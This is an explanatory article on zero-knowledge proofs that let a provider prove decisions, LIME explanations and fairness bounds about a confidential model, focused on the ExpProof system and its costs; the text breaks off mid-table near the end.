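# Zero-knowledge proofs of explanations and fairness claims for confidential models

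## How a provider can prove something about a model it keeps secret

Zero-knowledge proofs about machine-learning models are cryptographic methods that let a company convince outsiders that a claim about its model is true while keeping the model secret. The claim may concern one output (the model refused this application), the explanation that came with the output, or the model as a whole, such as a limit on how differently it treats two groups of people. Cryptographers have worked on zero-knowledge proofs since the 1980s, and formal definitions of fair classification go back to about 2011. Systems that combine them are recent, most of them from 2023 or later, and most of the evidence comes from small models that work on tables of personal data such as credit records.

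These proofs all involve two parties. The provider holds the secret model, makes the predictions and produces the proofs. The verifier, who may be an applicant, an auditor or a regulator, checks a proof without seeing the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs).

Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan. She receives the decision, an explanation listing the features that counted most against her, and an assurance that the bank's model treats applicants fairly. The bank keeps the model secret, so she has to take all of this on trust. She cannot even tell whether the decision, the explanation and the assurance all concern the same model. The bank might decide with model A, which uses income, debt and postcode, and keep a second model B, which uses only income and debt. If B would also refuse her, the bank can run its explanation software on B and report that her debt was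 too high, which is a correct explanation of B even though A made the decision. When an auditor measures how the bank treats different neighbourhoods, the bank can again provide B instead of A.

In model swapping, a provider can use one model for predictions and another for explanations, switch models for particular inputs, or change the model after an audit (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, *ExpProof*, 2025). *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case of a bank that keeps different models for different customers. Providers have a motive to swap models because an applicant could use a truthful explanation in court as evidence of discrimination. According to *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022), a provider whose interests oppose the applicant's wants an accurate classifier and explanations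 that nobody can contest. Many different explanations fit the same decision, so the provider has many to choose from.

Providers refuse to publish their models' weights because the weights are a trade secret, but there are better reasons to keep them private. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that an outsider who has the weights can mount stronger attacks on the model and may recover information about people in the training data. The usual compromise is a third-party audit, but this requires an auditor whom both sides trust, measures fairness on only one reference dataset, and doesn't prove that the provider later uses the audited model to serve customers. Applicants could in principle check whether explanations are consistent with each other, but this requires many decisions and their explanations, and a single applicant has only one of each.

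### Commitments and proofs

Cryptography deals with swapping by means of a commitment. Before it takes any applications, the bank computes

com = Commit(W; r)

and publishes com, a short string. W stands for the weights and r for a random number that the bank draws and keeps secret along with them. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, require two properties of such a scheme. It must be hiding, so that com reveals nothing about W, and binding, so that no feasible amount of computation turns up a different set of weights that the bank could later pass off as the content of the same com. The random number is there for the sake of hiding. Without it, a competitor who had a guess at the weights could recompute the string and compare.

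A commitment proves very little by itself, because the bank can commit to a discriminatory model as easily as to a fair one. But it gives the applicant a fixed reference, so that later claims can be about "the weights behind com". This works only if everyone has the same com. A bank that gave each customer a private commitment could still use a separate model for each of them, so com must be public or carry an auditor's signature, an option that Luck and colleagues mention. The model's architecture, meaning the number of layers and how they connect, is usually public.

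The provider can then use a zero-knowledge proof to prove a claim about the model committed to in the string. The proof has a public part, the statement, and a part known only to the provider, the witness. For the refused loan, the statement consists of com, the applicant's data x and the decision "refuse", and the witness consists of W and r. The provider proves that it knows a W and an r for which Commit(W; r) = com and the model with weights W returns "refuse" on x. Cryptographers call this a proof of inference and use it as a component in many larger proofs.

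Such a proof system must provide three guarantees. Completeness means that a provider who follows the protocol and has a true statement always convinces an honest verifier. Soundness means that a cheating provider, whatever its strategy, has only a negligible probability of getting a false statement accepted. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing about the witness beyond the fact that the statement is true.

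The word "knows" in the bank's claim matters because, with some commitment schemes, every possible set of weights matches com under some random number. A proof that suitable weights merely exist would then be uninformative. Luck and colleagues therefore require knowledge soundness, which means that if the verifier accepts, the provider must have a valid witness. Because the commitment is binding, the provider cannot have two different sets of weights that match com.

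A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the statement it proves, but that statement is public. If the bank proves a decision and an explanation, the applicant learns both, and someone who collects thousands of decisions and explanations can learn a good deal about the model, just as they could without any cryptography.

In many of these protocols, the verifier sends random challenges and the provider answers them. A standard technique, the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, replaces the verifier's challenges with values that the provider must compute from its own earlier messages, using a hash function whose outputs it cannot control. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes the result as a self-contained proof that any verifier can check independently. A bank with a million applicants would therefore not need to run a separate exchange with each of them.

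### Turning a model into a circuit

The provider must first express its claim as a circuit, the form that modern proof systems work on. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications on the integers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a large prime and every result is reduced modulo p. (A negative number such as −25 becomes p − 25.) In principle, any computable function can be written this way. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network, is easy to express, but fractions, comparisons and functions such as the exponential can't be expressed directly.

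Quantization takes care of the fractions: the provider multiplies every real number by a scale and rounds to an integer. Take a model that computes a score from two inputs, 4 and 2, with weights 0.5 and −0.25. The score is 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. At a scale of 100 the weights become 50 and −25, and the inputs become 400 and 200. The circuit computes

50 × 400 + (−25) × 200 = 20,000 − 5,000 = 15,000.

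Each product multiplies two numbers at scale 100, so the result stands at scale 10,000, and 15,000 / 10,000 = 1.5.

The answer here is exact because the numbers were convenient. Suppose the bank approves every score of 2 or more, and another model has a single weight of 1/3. At scale 100, this weight becomes 33. For an applicant whose input is 6, the true score is exactly 2, but the circuit computes 33 × 600 = 19,800, which represents 1.98. The original model approves her and the quantized one refuses her. In a deep network, each layer also multiplies the scale by another 100, so the provider has to reduce it between layers. Zhong and colleagues do this by rounding down, which adds a little more error each time.

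In *ExpProof*, Yadav and colleagues kept four decimal places when quantizing small networks, and test accuracy fell by about 1%, which is probably tolerable for most purposes. But the proof covers only the quantized model, so a bank that makes decisions with the original is, strictly, using a model the proof doesn't cover.

Comparisons need another method, because integers that wrap round modulo p have no built-in order. To prove that the score of 15,000 is below the threshold of 20,000, the provider computes 19,999 − 15,000 = 4,999 and proves that the result appears in a public table of the integers from 0 up to some limit. If the score were 25,000, the difference would be −5,001, which the circuit represents as p − 5,001, a number far too large to be in the table. A proof that secret values all appear in a public table is called a lookup argument, or a range proof when the table contains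 consecutive integers. If the range is too long for one table, the provider can split each number into digits and look those up separately.

The same trick handles functions that are awkward to express through additions and multiplications alone. The table then contains pairs (z, f(z)), and the provider proves that its secret input and output appear together as one of the pairs. A table works well for ReLU, a function commonly used in networks that replaces negative numbers with zero, and *ExpProof* uses one for the exponential. The alternative is to express the function as a polynomial, but a polynomial that reproduces an arbitrary table of 65,536 values can need a degree of 65,535. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) builds its proof system around lookups because, without special techniques, the non-linear functions often account for the largest share of the work of proving. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI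 x Crypto* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion for the field as a whole and identifies number representation as the other main source of work.

### Checking an answer instead of recomputing it

Much of the skill in designing these systems is in keeping work out of the circuit. Suppose a claim involves the square root of 2,000,000, rounded down. Finding a square root takes a search or an iterative method, but the provider can do this outside the circuit, on an ordinary computer. The circuit then only has to check that 1,414² = 1,999,396 is at most 2,000,000 and that 1,415² = 2,002,225 is more, which takes two multiplications and two range proofs. It needs both comparisons. If it tested only whether s² ≤ 2,000,000, it would accept s = 0, and a dishonest provider could use that value. Designers therefore have to show that their reduced list of checks accepts only correct values.

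*ExpProof* contains a more serious example. Its explanation method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the secret model's outputs near one applicant. This fitting is an optimization problem that takes a lot of computation to solve inside a circuit. Yadav and colleagues let the provider solve it elsewhere and supply the solution with a second set of numbers, which the circuit uses to compute a lower bound on the best value any solution could reach. If the supplied solution's value is within a small tolerance of that bound, it is at least that close to the optimum, however the provider found it. Zhong and colleagues apply the same principle to much larger networks. The provider searches for bounds on the network's behaviour outside the proof, and the circuit only checks them.

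The verifier also saves work by using randomness. The classic example, given in lecture slides from Georgetown University, is Freivalds' protocol, which checks a claim that a matrix C is the product of two n × n matrices A and B. Recomputing the product by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. The verifier instead picks a random number, forms a vector v from its powers, and checks whether C·v equals A·(B·v), which takes about 3n² multiplications. If C is correct, the two sides always match. If even one entry is wrong, they match with probability at most n divided by the number of values the verifier could have picked. For n = 1,000, this takes about three million multiplications instead of a billion, and if the verifier picks from about 2⁶¹ values, the chance of missing an error is below one in 10¹⁵.

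In Freivalds' protocol, the verifier sees all three matrices, whereas zero-knowledge systems run similar random tests on committed values. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes one such protocol for neural networks. The protocol works back from the claimed output to the input, and at each layer of the circuit it reduces checking the whole layer to checking one equation at a random point.

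The provider has to run the model and then build a proof, which can take far longer. Sanjaya and colleagues measured an existing system on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Producing the response to a 64-token input took 94.55 milliseconds. Proving that the response was correct took 147.7 seconds on the same 192-core machine, roughly 1,560 times as long.

Papers in this field report three measurements: proving time, verification time and proof size. Proving time matters to the provider, especially when every applicant needs a new proof. Verification time and proof size matter to the applicant, who may have only a phone. To prove an explanation of one decision by a network with two layers of 16 units, *ExpProof* needs at most about 1.5 minutes for proving, 0.12 seconds for verification and 13 kilobytes for the proof. These figures depend heavily on the hardware and on what the circuit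 covers, so comparisons between papers are rough.

### Two definitions of fairness

Fairness has to be written as a formula before a circuit can check it, and the word "fair" does not specify which formula. Most of the systems use one of two definitions, which differ enough that a verifier learns little about one from a proof of the other.

Individual fairness is the requirement that similar people receive similar treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave it its original form. Their classifier M assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and for any two people x and y it must satisfy

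D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart the two distributions are and d how different the two people are for the task in question. For a model f that simply answers yes or no, *FairProof* has a local version, centred on one applicant x\*. Write u(x) for the features of x with the sensitive ones (race or sex, say) left out. The model is ε-individually fair at x\* if

f(x) = f(x\*) for every x with ‖u(x) − u(x\*)‖ ≤ ε.

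Anyone who differs from x\* by any amount in the sensitive features and by up to ε in the other features must get the same decision as x\*. A larger ε gives a stronger guarantee.

In the toy example above, the applicant with inputs 4 and 2 scores 1.5, and approval starts at 2. The nearest inputs that would win approval are at a distance of 0.5 / √(0.5² + 0.25²), about 0.89, so the model is individually fair at this applicant up to an ε of about 0.89. If the model instead adds 0.3 to the score of everyone in group B, a member of that group with the same inputs scores 1.8, and the nearest approved inputs are only about 0.36 away. The definition covers both groups at once, so the limit on ε drops to about 0.36 for this applicant, whichever group she belongs to. With a bonus of 0.6, the member of group B scores 2.1 and gets the loan, so the model is not individually fair at this applicant for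 any ε, including zero.

How well this definition protects people depends heavily on the measure of similarity. If the bank classes postcode as a non-sensitive feature, two people with equal incomes from different districts may count as very different, and the definition then allows the bank to treat them differently. Dwork and colleagues acknowledged this and wanted the measure to be public and open to discussion. They expected that a regulator or a civil rights organization would typically supply it. Cryptography can prove that a model respects a given measure, but people still have to debate whether the measure is sensible.

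The demographic parity gap concerns groups, and takes no interest in who within a group gets what. It is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. For a model h and an audit dataset S, the set of records on which someone measures the model, Luck and colleagues write it as

gap(h, S) = | (1/n₀) Σ 1[h(x) = 1] − (1/n₁) Σ 1[h(x) = 1] |,

where the first sum runs over the n₀ people in S from one group, the second over the n₁ people from the other, and 1[h(x) = 1] counts 1 for each approval and 0 for each refusal. If S contains 200 people from group A, of whom the model approves 120, and 100 people from group B, of whom it approves 45, the rates are 60% and 45% and the gap is 0.15. In a zero-knowledge setting the provider would normally prove only that the gap is at most some public threshold t. With t = 0.20 this model passes, and the verifier does not learn whether the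 true figure is 0.15 or 0.02.

Either property can hold without the other. A bank that approves 60% of both groups has a gap of zero, even if it picks the strongest candidates from one group and deliberately picks poor ones from the other, perhaps so that it can point to their defaults later. Dwork and colleagues constructed examples like this to show that parity does not protect individuals. Conversely, a model that approves everyone above a fixed income and looks at nothing else always gives two people with the same income the same decision, but if 60% of group A and 45% of group B earn enough, the gap is 0.15 again. Dwork and colleagues showed that their individual condition guarantees parity between two groups only when the groups already resemble each other closely under the chosen measure of similarity. The two properties can also conflict. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness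 and Individual Fairness* (2024) proves that, under two assumptions, the predictor with the lowest squared error among those with exact parity must violate a standard form of individual fairness, however loosely its constant is set.

### Questions for any such proof

When the bank's letter promises a "proof of fairness", the applicant should first ask which model it is about. The bank should point her to a commitment that she and other customers can look up, made before the bank knew who would apply. Then she should ask for the exact statement that was proved, including its definition of fairness, its threshold and its list of sensitive features, because a bank can prove a weak bound with the same certainty as a strong one.

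The hardest of these questions is often which data the statement refers to. A proof about the parity gap on an audit dataset S covers only the people in S. Luck and colleagues stress that soundness prevents the provider from lying about that gap, but that the gap among next month's applicants can be very different. Some proofs, such as a guarantee of individual fairness around a single applicant, need no dataset. A proof of training, which shows that the committed weights came from a stated training procedure, also involves the training data, which the provider usually chose.

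Finally, the provider must show that the model in use is the one it committed to. A bank can commit to model B, prove that B has a small fairness gap, and still make decisions with model A. *OATH* (2024) calls this problem "fairness noncompliance" and notes that it has had less attention than the design of fair models. The proof about B would not expose the substitution, but a proof of inference for the decision itself, checked against the same commitment, would. An applicant who is refused without such a proof has no cryptographic evidence that the certified model processed her application.

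## ExpProof: proving that a LIME explanation was computed as promised

ExpProof lets a provider attach a zero-knowledge proof to each explanation it gives an applicant. The proof ties the decision and the explanation to one published commitment, so a bank cannot make the decision with one model and explain another. Yadav and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, and to their knowledge nobody had proved explanations of a confidential model before. The closest related work is about training data instead of input features. *ZK-Value* (2026) proves scores that measure how much individual training records are worth to a model. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) lets a verifier with little computing power check claims about how a model's prediction depends on its training data.

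### How LIME explains one decision

ExpProof's explanations come from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME treats the model as a black box, feeding it inputs and recording the answers. A model's decision boundary may be very curved overall, but a small piece of it often looks nearly straight, so a linear model may describe it well enough near one applicant. For an applicant x, the version in ExpProof works like this:

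1. Draw n random points z₁, …, zₙ near x.
2. Give each point a weight πᵢ, which is smaller the further zᵢ is from x.
3. Run the secret model on each point and record its answer yᵢ.
4. Find the intercept b and the coefficients w that minimize (1/2n) Σ πᵢ(yᵢ − b − w·zᵢ)² + α Σ |wⱼ|.
5. Report the K largest coefficients and the features they belong to.

The first part of the formula in step 4 measures how badly the linear model fits the answers. The second part penalizes large coefficients and tends to set the less useful ones to exactly zero, which keeps the explanation short. Statisticians call this kind of fit the LASSO.

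The model from the earlier example computes 0.5 × income − 0.25 × debt and approves scores of 2 or more. An applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 2.2 scores 1.95 and narrowly misses approval. If LIME draws points from a normal distribution around her inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each, the model approves about a third of them, mostly those with more income and less debt. If LIME weights the points equally and applies no penalty, the fitted coefficients approach 1.61 for income and −0.81 for debt as the number of points grows. The income coefficient is about twice the size of the debt coefficient, as in the model itself, although LIME has no access to the model's weights.

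If α is 0.04, the penalty in this example pulls each coefficient towards zero by α divided by the variance of the samples, or 0.04 / 0.2² = 1. The coefficient for income drops to 0.61 and the one for debt to zero. The applicant would read that only her income counted, even though the bank had run LIME correctly.

A provider that can pick its settings after seeing the application can therefore also pick its explanation, at least to some extent. The bandwidth, which controls how quickly the weights in step 2 fall with distance, also affects the explanation. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) plots a word whose coefficient is negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. A promise to use "the default settings" is still ambiguous, because papers give different default bandwidths. For a model with d features, Yadav and colleagues give 0.75√d, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020)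 gives 0.75d, and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) gives √(0.75d). With 23 features these come to about 3.6, 17.3 and 4.2. By default, the LIME software also uses ridge regression, which penalizes squared coefficients and rarely sets any to exactly zero, so ExpProof's explanations may not match those of an ordinary installation.

### The setup and the proof

Yadav and colleagues designed ExpProof to meet five requirements. The provider must use the same model for every applicant, use that model for both the decision and the explanation, and run the explanation method correctly. The applicant must learn nothing about the weights beyond what the decision and explanation reveal. The proofs must also be complete and sound.

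The protocol has two phases. In the first, before any application arrives, the provider draws a secret random number r_p and publishes two commitments, one to the model's weights W and one to r_p. The configuration, which is also public, includes the model's architecture, how LIME samples and weights its points, the penalty α and the error allowed in the linear fit. Because α is public, the bank in the example can't raise it for one particular customer.

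In the second phase, the applicant sends her data x and a random number r_v of her own. The provider computes the decision and the LIME explanation, builds a proof and returns all three. She checks the proof against the two commitments, the configuration, her data and random number, and the decision and explanation she received. The sampled points, the model's outputs at those points and the full list of coefficients stay in the witness, so she sees only the K coefficients the provider reports.

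The bank proves all the checks together as a single circuit. The circuit uses the same secret W to check the commitment, the decision and every answer that LIME used, so the bank cannot swap models between checks.

### Random samples that neither side can choose

LIME's result depends on which points it draws at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting a linear model to sampled neighbours introduces uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook. A dishonest provider could exploit this. If postcode appears among the top five features for 90% of random draws, a bank that controlled the draw would need about ten attempts, on average, to find an explanation without postcode. It could then prove that it ran LIME correctly on that draw.

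Drawing more points reduces the problem. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* proves that, for tabular data, the explanations settle around a fixed value once the sample is large enough. But every extra point requires another proof of inference from the provider, so ExpProof instead takes the choice of points away from the provider.

It does this by adding the two random numbers. The key for the draw is

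k = r_p + r_v (modulo p).

The provider committed to r_p before it knew r_v, so it couldn't choose r_p to suit r_v. The key is just as unpredictable to the applicant, who doesn't know r_p, so she can't work out which points LIME used. The provider then computes h₁ = Poseidon(k, 1), h₂ = Poseidon(k, 2) and so on. Poseidon is a hash function designed to need few operations inside a circuit. Its outputs look random, but anyone who knows k can compute the same ones, so the circuit can check every hash.

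A hash has far more bits than one coordinate of a sampled point requires, so the provider cuts each hash into pieces and uses one piece per coordinate. If a hash had 250 bits and a coordinate took 10, one hash would supply 25 coordinates. Sampling 300 points with 23 features each would then take 6,900 coordinates, or 276 hashes.

The provider splits the hash into pieces outside the circuit, and the circuit checks that they recombine into the hash, much as 7, 2 and 5 give 725 as 7 × 100 + 2 × 10 + 5. The circuit must also check that each piece is in range. Otherwise the provider could submit 6, 12 and 5, which also give 725, and would have some freedom to choose its samples.

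These pieces are uniformly distributed, with every value in the range equally likely. One version of LIME uses them directly, and its points fill a small box around the applicant. Another version draws from a normal distribution, so the provider passes each number through the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This inverse turns 0.5 into 0, about 0.84 into 1 and 0.975 into 1.96, and multiplying the result by 0.2 gives the intended spread. The circuit looks up the inverse's values in a public table.

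This arrangement has two gaps, neither very serious. A provider that dislikes an explanation could claim a technical fault and ask the applicant for a new random number, which would give it another draw. Someone would have to record failed requests to notice this. Anyone can also check the finished proof, but a journalist or judge who does so later has to trust that r_v came from the applicant and that she didn't agree on it with the bank.

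### Weights and predictions

With the exponential kernel, a sampled point's weight decreases exponentially with its squared distance from the applicant, and the circuit reads the weight from another public table.

ExpProof can also leave the kernel out and give every point a weight of 1. In the published experiments, this could hardly have changed the explanations, because nearly all the kernel weights were close to 1 anyway. The points had a standard deviation of 0.2 in each feature, so with d features a typical squared distance is 0.04d, while the squared bandwidth is 0.5625d. The d cancels, and a typical point gets a weight of exp(−0.04 / 0.5625), about 0.93. (If the formula halves the exponent, as in some descriptions of LIME, the weight is 0.97.)

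Proving the predictions takes more work. The linear model is fitted to the secret model's predictions, so a provider that could invent them could produce any explanation it liked. ExpProof therefore includes a proof of inference for every sampled point, using the inference circuit from ezkl, an open-source library that turns machine-learning models into circuits. With 300 sampled points and the decision being explained, the circuit runs the model 301 times. A network with 23 inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output needs 23 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 = 640 multiplications per prediction, so 301 predictions need about 193,000, plus a lookup for each ReLU.

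### Checking the linear fit

The provider solves the LASSO problem of step 4 outside the circuit and rounds the coefficients. The circuit then checks that the rounded coefficients are close enough to the optimum, without computing the optimum.

A problem with a single coefficient shows how this is possible. Let the provider minimize

P(w) = 0.5(w − 3)² + |w|.

The optimum is w = 2, where P(2) = 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. If the provider rounds badly and submits w = 1.9, the result is P(1.9) = 0.605 + 1.9 = 2.505. A verifier who sees only 2.505 can't tell whether some other w would have given P(w) = 1.

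The provider settles this by supplying a second number v, which has to lie between −1 and 1. For any such v, |w| is at least vw, whatever w is. Therefore

P(w) ≥ 0.5(w − 3)² + vw.

The right-hand side is a parabola in w. Its lowest point is at w = 3 − v, where its value is

g(v) = 3v − 0.5v².

So g(v) is a lower bound on P(w) for every w, including the best one. With v = 1, the bound is g(1) = 2.5. The submitted solution has a value of 2.505, so it is at most 0.005 above the optimum. The difference P(w) − g(v) is called the duality gap, and optimization software routinely uses it to decide when to stop. The circuit evaluates the two short formulas for P(w) and g(v) and checks that the gap is within the tolerance.

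The provider doesn't need to know the optimum to find a good v. It can take the error of its own solution, 3 − 1.9 = 1.1, and shrink it to 1 to fit the permitted range. If it picks a worse v, it only harms itself. With v = 0.9, the bound is 2.295, the gap is 0.21, and a strict verifier would reject a good solution.

ExpProof has to check that v is within its allowed range, as well as checking the gap. Otherwise, a dishonest provider could claim that the feature has no effect by submitting w = 0, which has a value of P(0) = 4.5, with v = 3. The circuit would compute g(3) = 9 − 4.5 = 4.5, find a gap of zero and accept. In the real problem, v has one entry for each sampled point. For every feature, the circuit multiplies these entries by the points' values in that feature, adds the products and checks that the sum is between −α and α.

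A small gap guarantees a nearly optimal value of P, but the applicant cares about the coefficients. In the example the two are closely linked, since a gap of 0.005 means that w is within √(2 × 0.005) = 0.1 of the optimum. For the full problem, Yadav and colleagues bound the distance between the submitted and the optimal coefficients by a constant times √(nε)/λ. Here ε is the permitted gap and λ, the smallest non-zero singular value of the matrix of samples, measures how much the points vary in the direction where they vary least. LIME's points lie close together, so λ is small and the bound is rather loose. For 300 points with a standard deviation of 0.2 and 23 features, a rough calculation puts λ at about 2.5. With a permitted gap of 0.001, the bound would then allow the coefficients to be off by about 0.3 in total. An error of that size couldn't reverse the order of income and debt in the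 example, where the coefficients were 1.61 and −0.81, but on a list of 23 features it could easily swap the fifth and the sixth, which would help a provider that would rather not mention the fifth.

The tolerance therefore has to be public and small. Yadav and colleagues would like the verifier or a regulator to set it, because a provider that chose it freely could make the check meaningless.

In the last step, the provider reports K coefficients. The circuit sorts the full secret list of coefficients and checks that the reported values are the top K and belong to the stated features. Without this check, the bank could compute every coefficient correctly and then leave postcode out of the explanation, even if it belonged in the top K.

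### BorderLIME, for applicants far from the boundary

Standard LIME doesn't show which features matter when all its sampled points get the same decision. The applicant from the earlier example, with an income of 4 and a debt of 2, scores 1.5. Suppose LIME samples from a box that reaches 0.2 in each direction. The most favourable point in this box has an income of 4.2 and a debt of 1.8, and scores 0.5 × 4.2 − 0.25 × 1.8 = 1.65. This is still too low for approval, so the model refuses every point in the box. A linear model fits these identical answers perfectly with an intercept and zero coefficients, so the explanation is a list of zeros, which ExpProof could prove was computed correctly.

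A large enough box would reach the approved region, but the wider the box, the less reason there is to expect a straight boundary inside it. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) argued in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* that changing the sampling settings can't fully solve this problem. They centred the sampling on a relevant place on the decision boundary instead of on the applicant, and compared the results with existing methods on four public datasets.

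BorderLIME adapts this idea to a circuit. It picks several random directions from the applicant, using the same jointly chosen randomness, and moves along each in equal steps. From the points where the model's decision differs from hers, it chooses a point the fewest steps away and runs standard LIME around it. In the example, suppose one direction is "more income, same debt" and each step is 0.1 long. Each step adds 0.05 to the score, so after ten steps the income is 5 and the score is exactly 2, which the model approves. Points sampled around there fall on both sides of the boundary, so LIME can again distinguish the effect of income from that of debt. If no direction leads to a different decision, BorderLIME uses the applicant's own position instead.

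A search along random directions is much easier to prove than a search for the nearest boundary point, but it can end much farther from the applicant. With 23 features, most random directions run almost parallel to the boundary. If the boundary is flat, the best of five random directions typically reaches it at about four times the shortest distance. Even though the circuit has checked every step of the search, the explanation may then describe a region that has little to do with this applicant.

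The step length comes from the stability radius, the largest distance within which no change to an applicant's data alters the decision. Much shorter steps would waste proofs of inference on points whose answer is already certain, and very long steps could skip a narrow region of the other class. The exact radius is hard to compute for a neural network, but FairProof can certify a related radius around an applicant and could be a source for this one.

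In their experiments, Yadav and colleagues chose the step length with a heuristic. They tried 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07, 0.1 and 0.15 and took the smallest value at which the walk found a different decision for all 50 test applicants. They acknowledge that this gives a practical estimate with no guarantee. The test shows that 250 steps of this length reach far enough, but it doesn't show that the decision is constant within one step. This probably doesn't matter for measuring computational overhead, but a bank that relied on BorderLIME would want a better-founded value, fixed before the first application.

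### How faithful the explanations were

The experiments used three public datasets standard in fairness research: Adult (14 features), Credit (23 features, on credit-card defaults) and German Credit (20 features). For each, Yadav and colleagues trained a neural network with two layers of 16 units and a random forest of five or six decision trees. LIME sampled 300 points and reported five features, and the results are averages over 50 people from the test data.

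The ExpProof paper measures fidelity by prediction similarity. It samples 1,000 new points around each person and calculates how often the linear explanation, used as a classifier, gives the same decision as the confidential model. A score of 1 means the two agree on every sampled point.

The versions of standard LIME scored about the same, with heavily overlapping error bars. Yadav and colleagues suspect that the neighbourhoods are too small for the sampling or the kernel to matter, and the weights of about 0.93 calculated above support this for the kernel. On the Credit data, which has the most features, sampling from a normal distribution did slightly better than sampling from a box. This difference was larger in BorderLIME. On Adult and German, box sampling caught up when it had three times as many points, which would add a lot of computation if each point needs a proof of inference.

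BorderLIME's explanations were as faithful as standard LIME's or more so. With 5,000 points instead of 300, fidelity rose for every version, and BorderLIME's was higher than standard LIME's for the neural networks and equal or higher for the forests.

Prediction similarity probably understates what BorderLIME adds, though. If the test points for the applicant who scores 1.5 are drawn from the same small box around her, the secret model refuses all 1,000. The all-zero explanation also predicts "refuse" for every point, so it gets a perfect score even though it gives her no information. Fidelity near the applicant is a reasonable requirement, but a high score is easy to get in the cases BorderLIME was built for.

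### What the proofs cost

The earlier figure of about 1.5 minutes per proof is the maximum across all versions of standard LIME on the neural networks. The next table compares LIME and BorderLIME in the version that samples from a normal distribution and omits the kernel.

| Model and method | Proving time | Verification time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.17 min | 0.11 s | 10.40 KB |
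| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.85 min | 0.30 s | 18.30 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.02 min | 0.14 s | 16.20 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 min | 0.44 s | 17.25 KB |

The server had 64 processors and 256 gigabytes of memory, but the program did not explicitly divide the work among the processors. In a summary for non-specialists, Yadav and colleagues say that ExpProof produces proofs in under two minutes. This is true of standard LIME on the neural networks, but proofs take slightly longer than that for the forests and much longer for BorderLIME.

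If each proof takes 1.17 minutes, a bank that refuses a thousand people a day would keep one such server busy for 19.5 hours a day. With BorderLIME, it would need more than three servers. Neither seems prohibitive for a lender of that size. Applicants can verify a proof in less than half a second, even in the slowest case.

Yadav and colleagues recommend the version in the table because the kernel and the normal distribution both add work, and only the normal distribution seemed to bring any benefit. The normal distribution adds work because the provider first generates uniform samples and then has to prove the conversion. The kernel requires a distance calculation and a lookup for every point.

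Most of the arithmetic is in the proofs of inference. On the Credit data, the predictions take about 193,000 multiplications, while the check of the linear fit takes only about 14,000 (300 × 23 for the gap and the same number again for the range of v). BorderLIME also has to evaluate the model along its walks. A circuit has a fixed layout and can't stop early, so it covers every step in every direction. The experiments' initial settings, five directions of 250 steps, add 1,250 predictions to the 301. The final runs used fewer directions where possible, and proving took about four times as long as for standard LIME.

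Some of the proving time doesn't depend on the model. Halo2, the proof system that ezkl uses, arranges a circuit as a grid, and every version of standard LIME used a grid of 2¹⁸ rows (about 262,000) and lookup tables of 200,000 entries. This is why proofs for the three datasets took nearly the same time, although one dataset has 14 features and another has 23. A somewhat larger network might therefore add little proving time until it outgrows the grid.

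Beyond that point, the work should grow roughly in proportion to the number of points multiplied by the size of the model. The published measurements are for 300 points. Scaling the 1.17 minutes linearly to the 5,000 points that gave better fidelity gives about 20 minutes per explanation, though the true figure could be much higher or lower. Larger models are a much bigger obstacle. Sanjaya and colleagues measured 147.7 seconds for the proof of a single GPT-2 response, so repeating it for 300 sampled inputs would take more than 12 hours. Proving many predictions together might reduce this time, but LIME would still need hundreds of predictions per explanation.

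## What a correctly proven explanation does and does not show

If an ExpProof proof checks out, the applicant knows that the bank ran LIME correctly, with settings it had fixed in advance, on the model that refused her. The proof does not show that the explanation will help her. Three years before ExpProof, Bordt, Finck and colleagues argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanations, which a separate algorithm such as LIME computes after the model has made its decision, fail when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. They do not object to using these explanations where everyone wants the same thing, for example when engineers debug their own model or a company develops a skin-cancer detector with doctors.

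### Why an honest calculation can still mislead

An applicant may want an explanation so that she can trust the decision, contest it or do better next time. These uses all depend on the explanation being true, but Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision. Its features describe people only coarsely, so a medical model that records age but not smoking may attribute a disease to a patient's age when smoking caused it. Even among the features the model does have, there is no unique mathematical way to divide up a decision. Every explanation method has to add its own assumptions, and many different assumptions are reasonable.

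In an adversarial setting, the provider chooses among explanation methods, which can disagree. Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain one model's prediction for one person. SHAP, which compares a person with a reference population, attributed much of the prediction to age. DiCE, which looks for changes that would reverse the decision, ranked capital gains as most important. The provider also chooses the model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP explained them differently even for a patient on whom they agreed. In another test, the explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. ExpProof would presumably accept a correct explanation of either classifier.

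The next table shows which of the provider's options ExpProof removes.

| What a provider could do | Under ExpProof |
|---|---|
| Explain a different model from the one that decided | Impossible |
| Run the explanation algorithm wrongly | Impossible, apart from a small permitted error in the fit |
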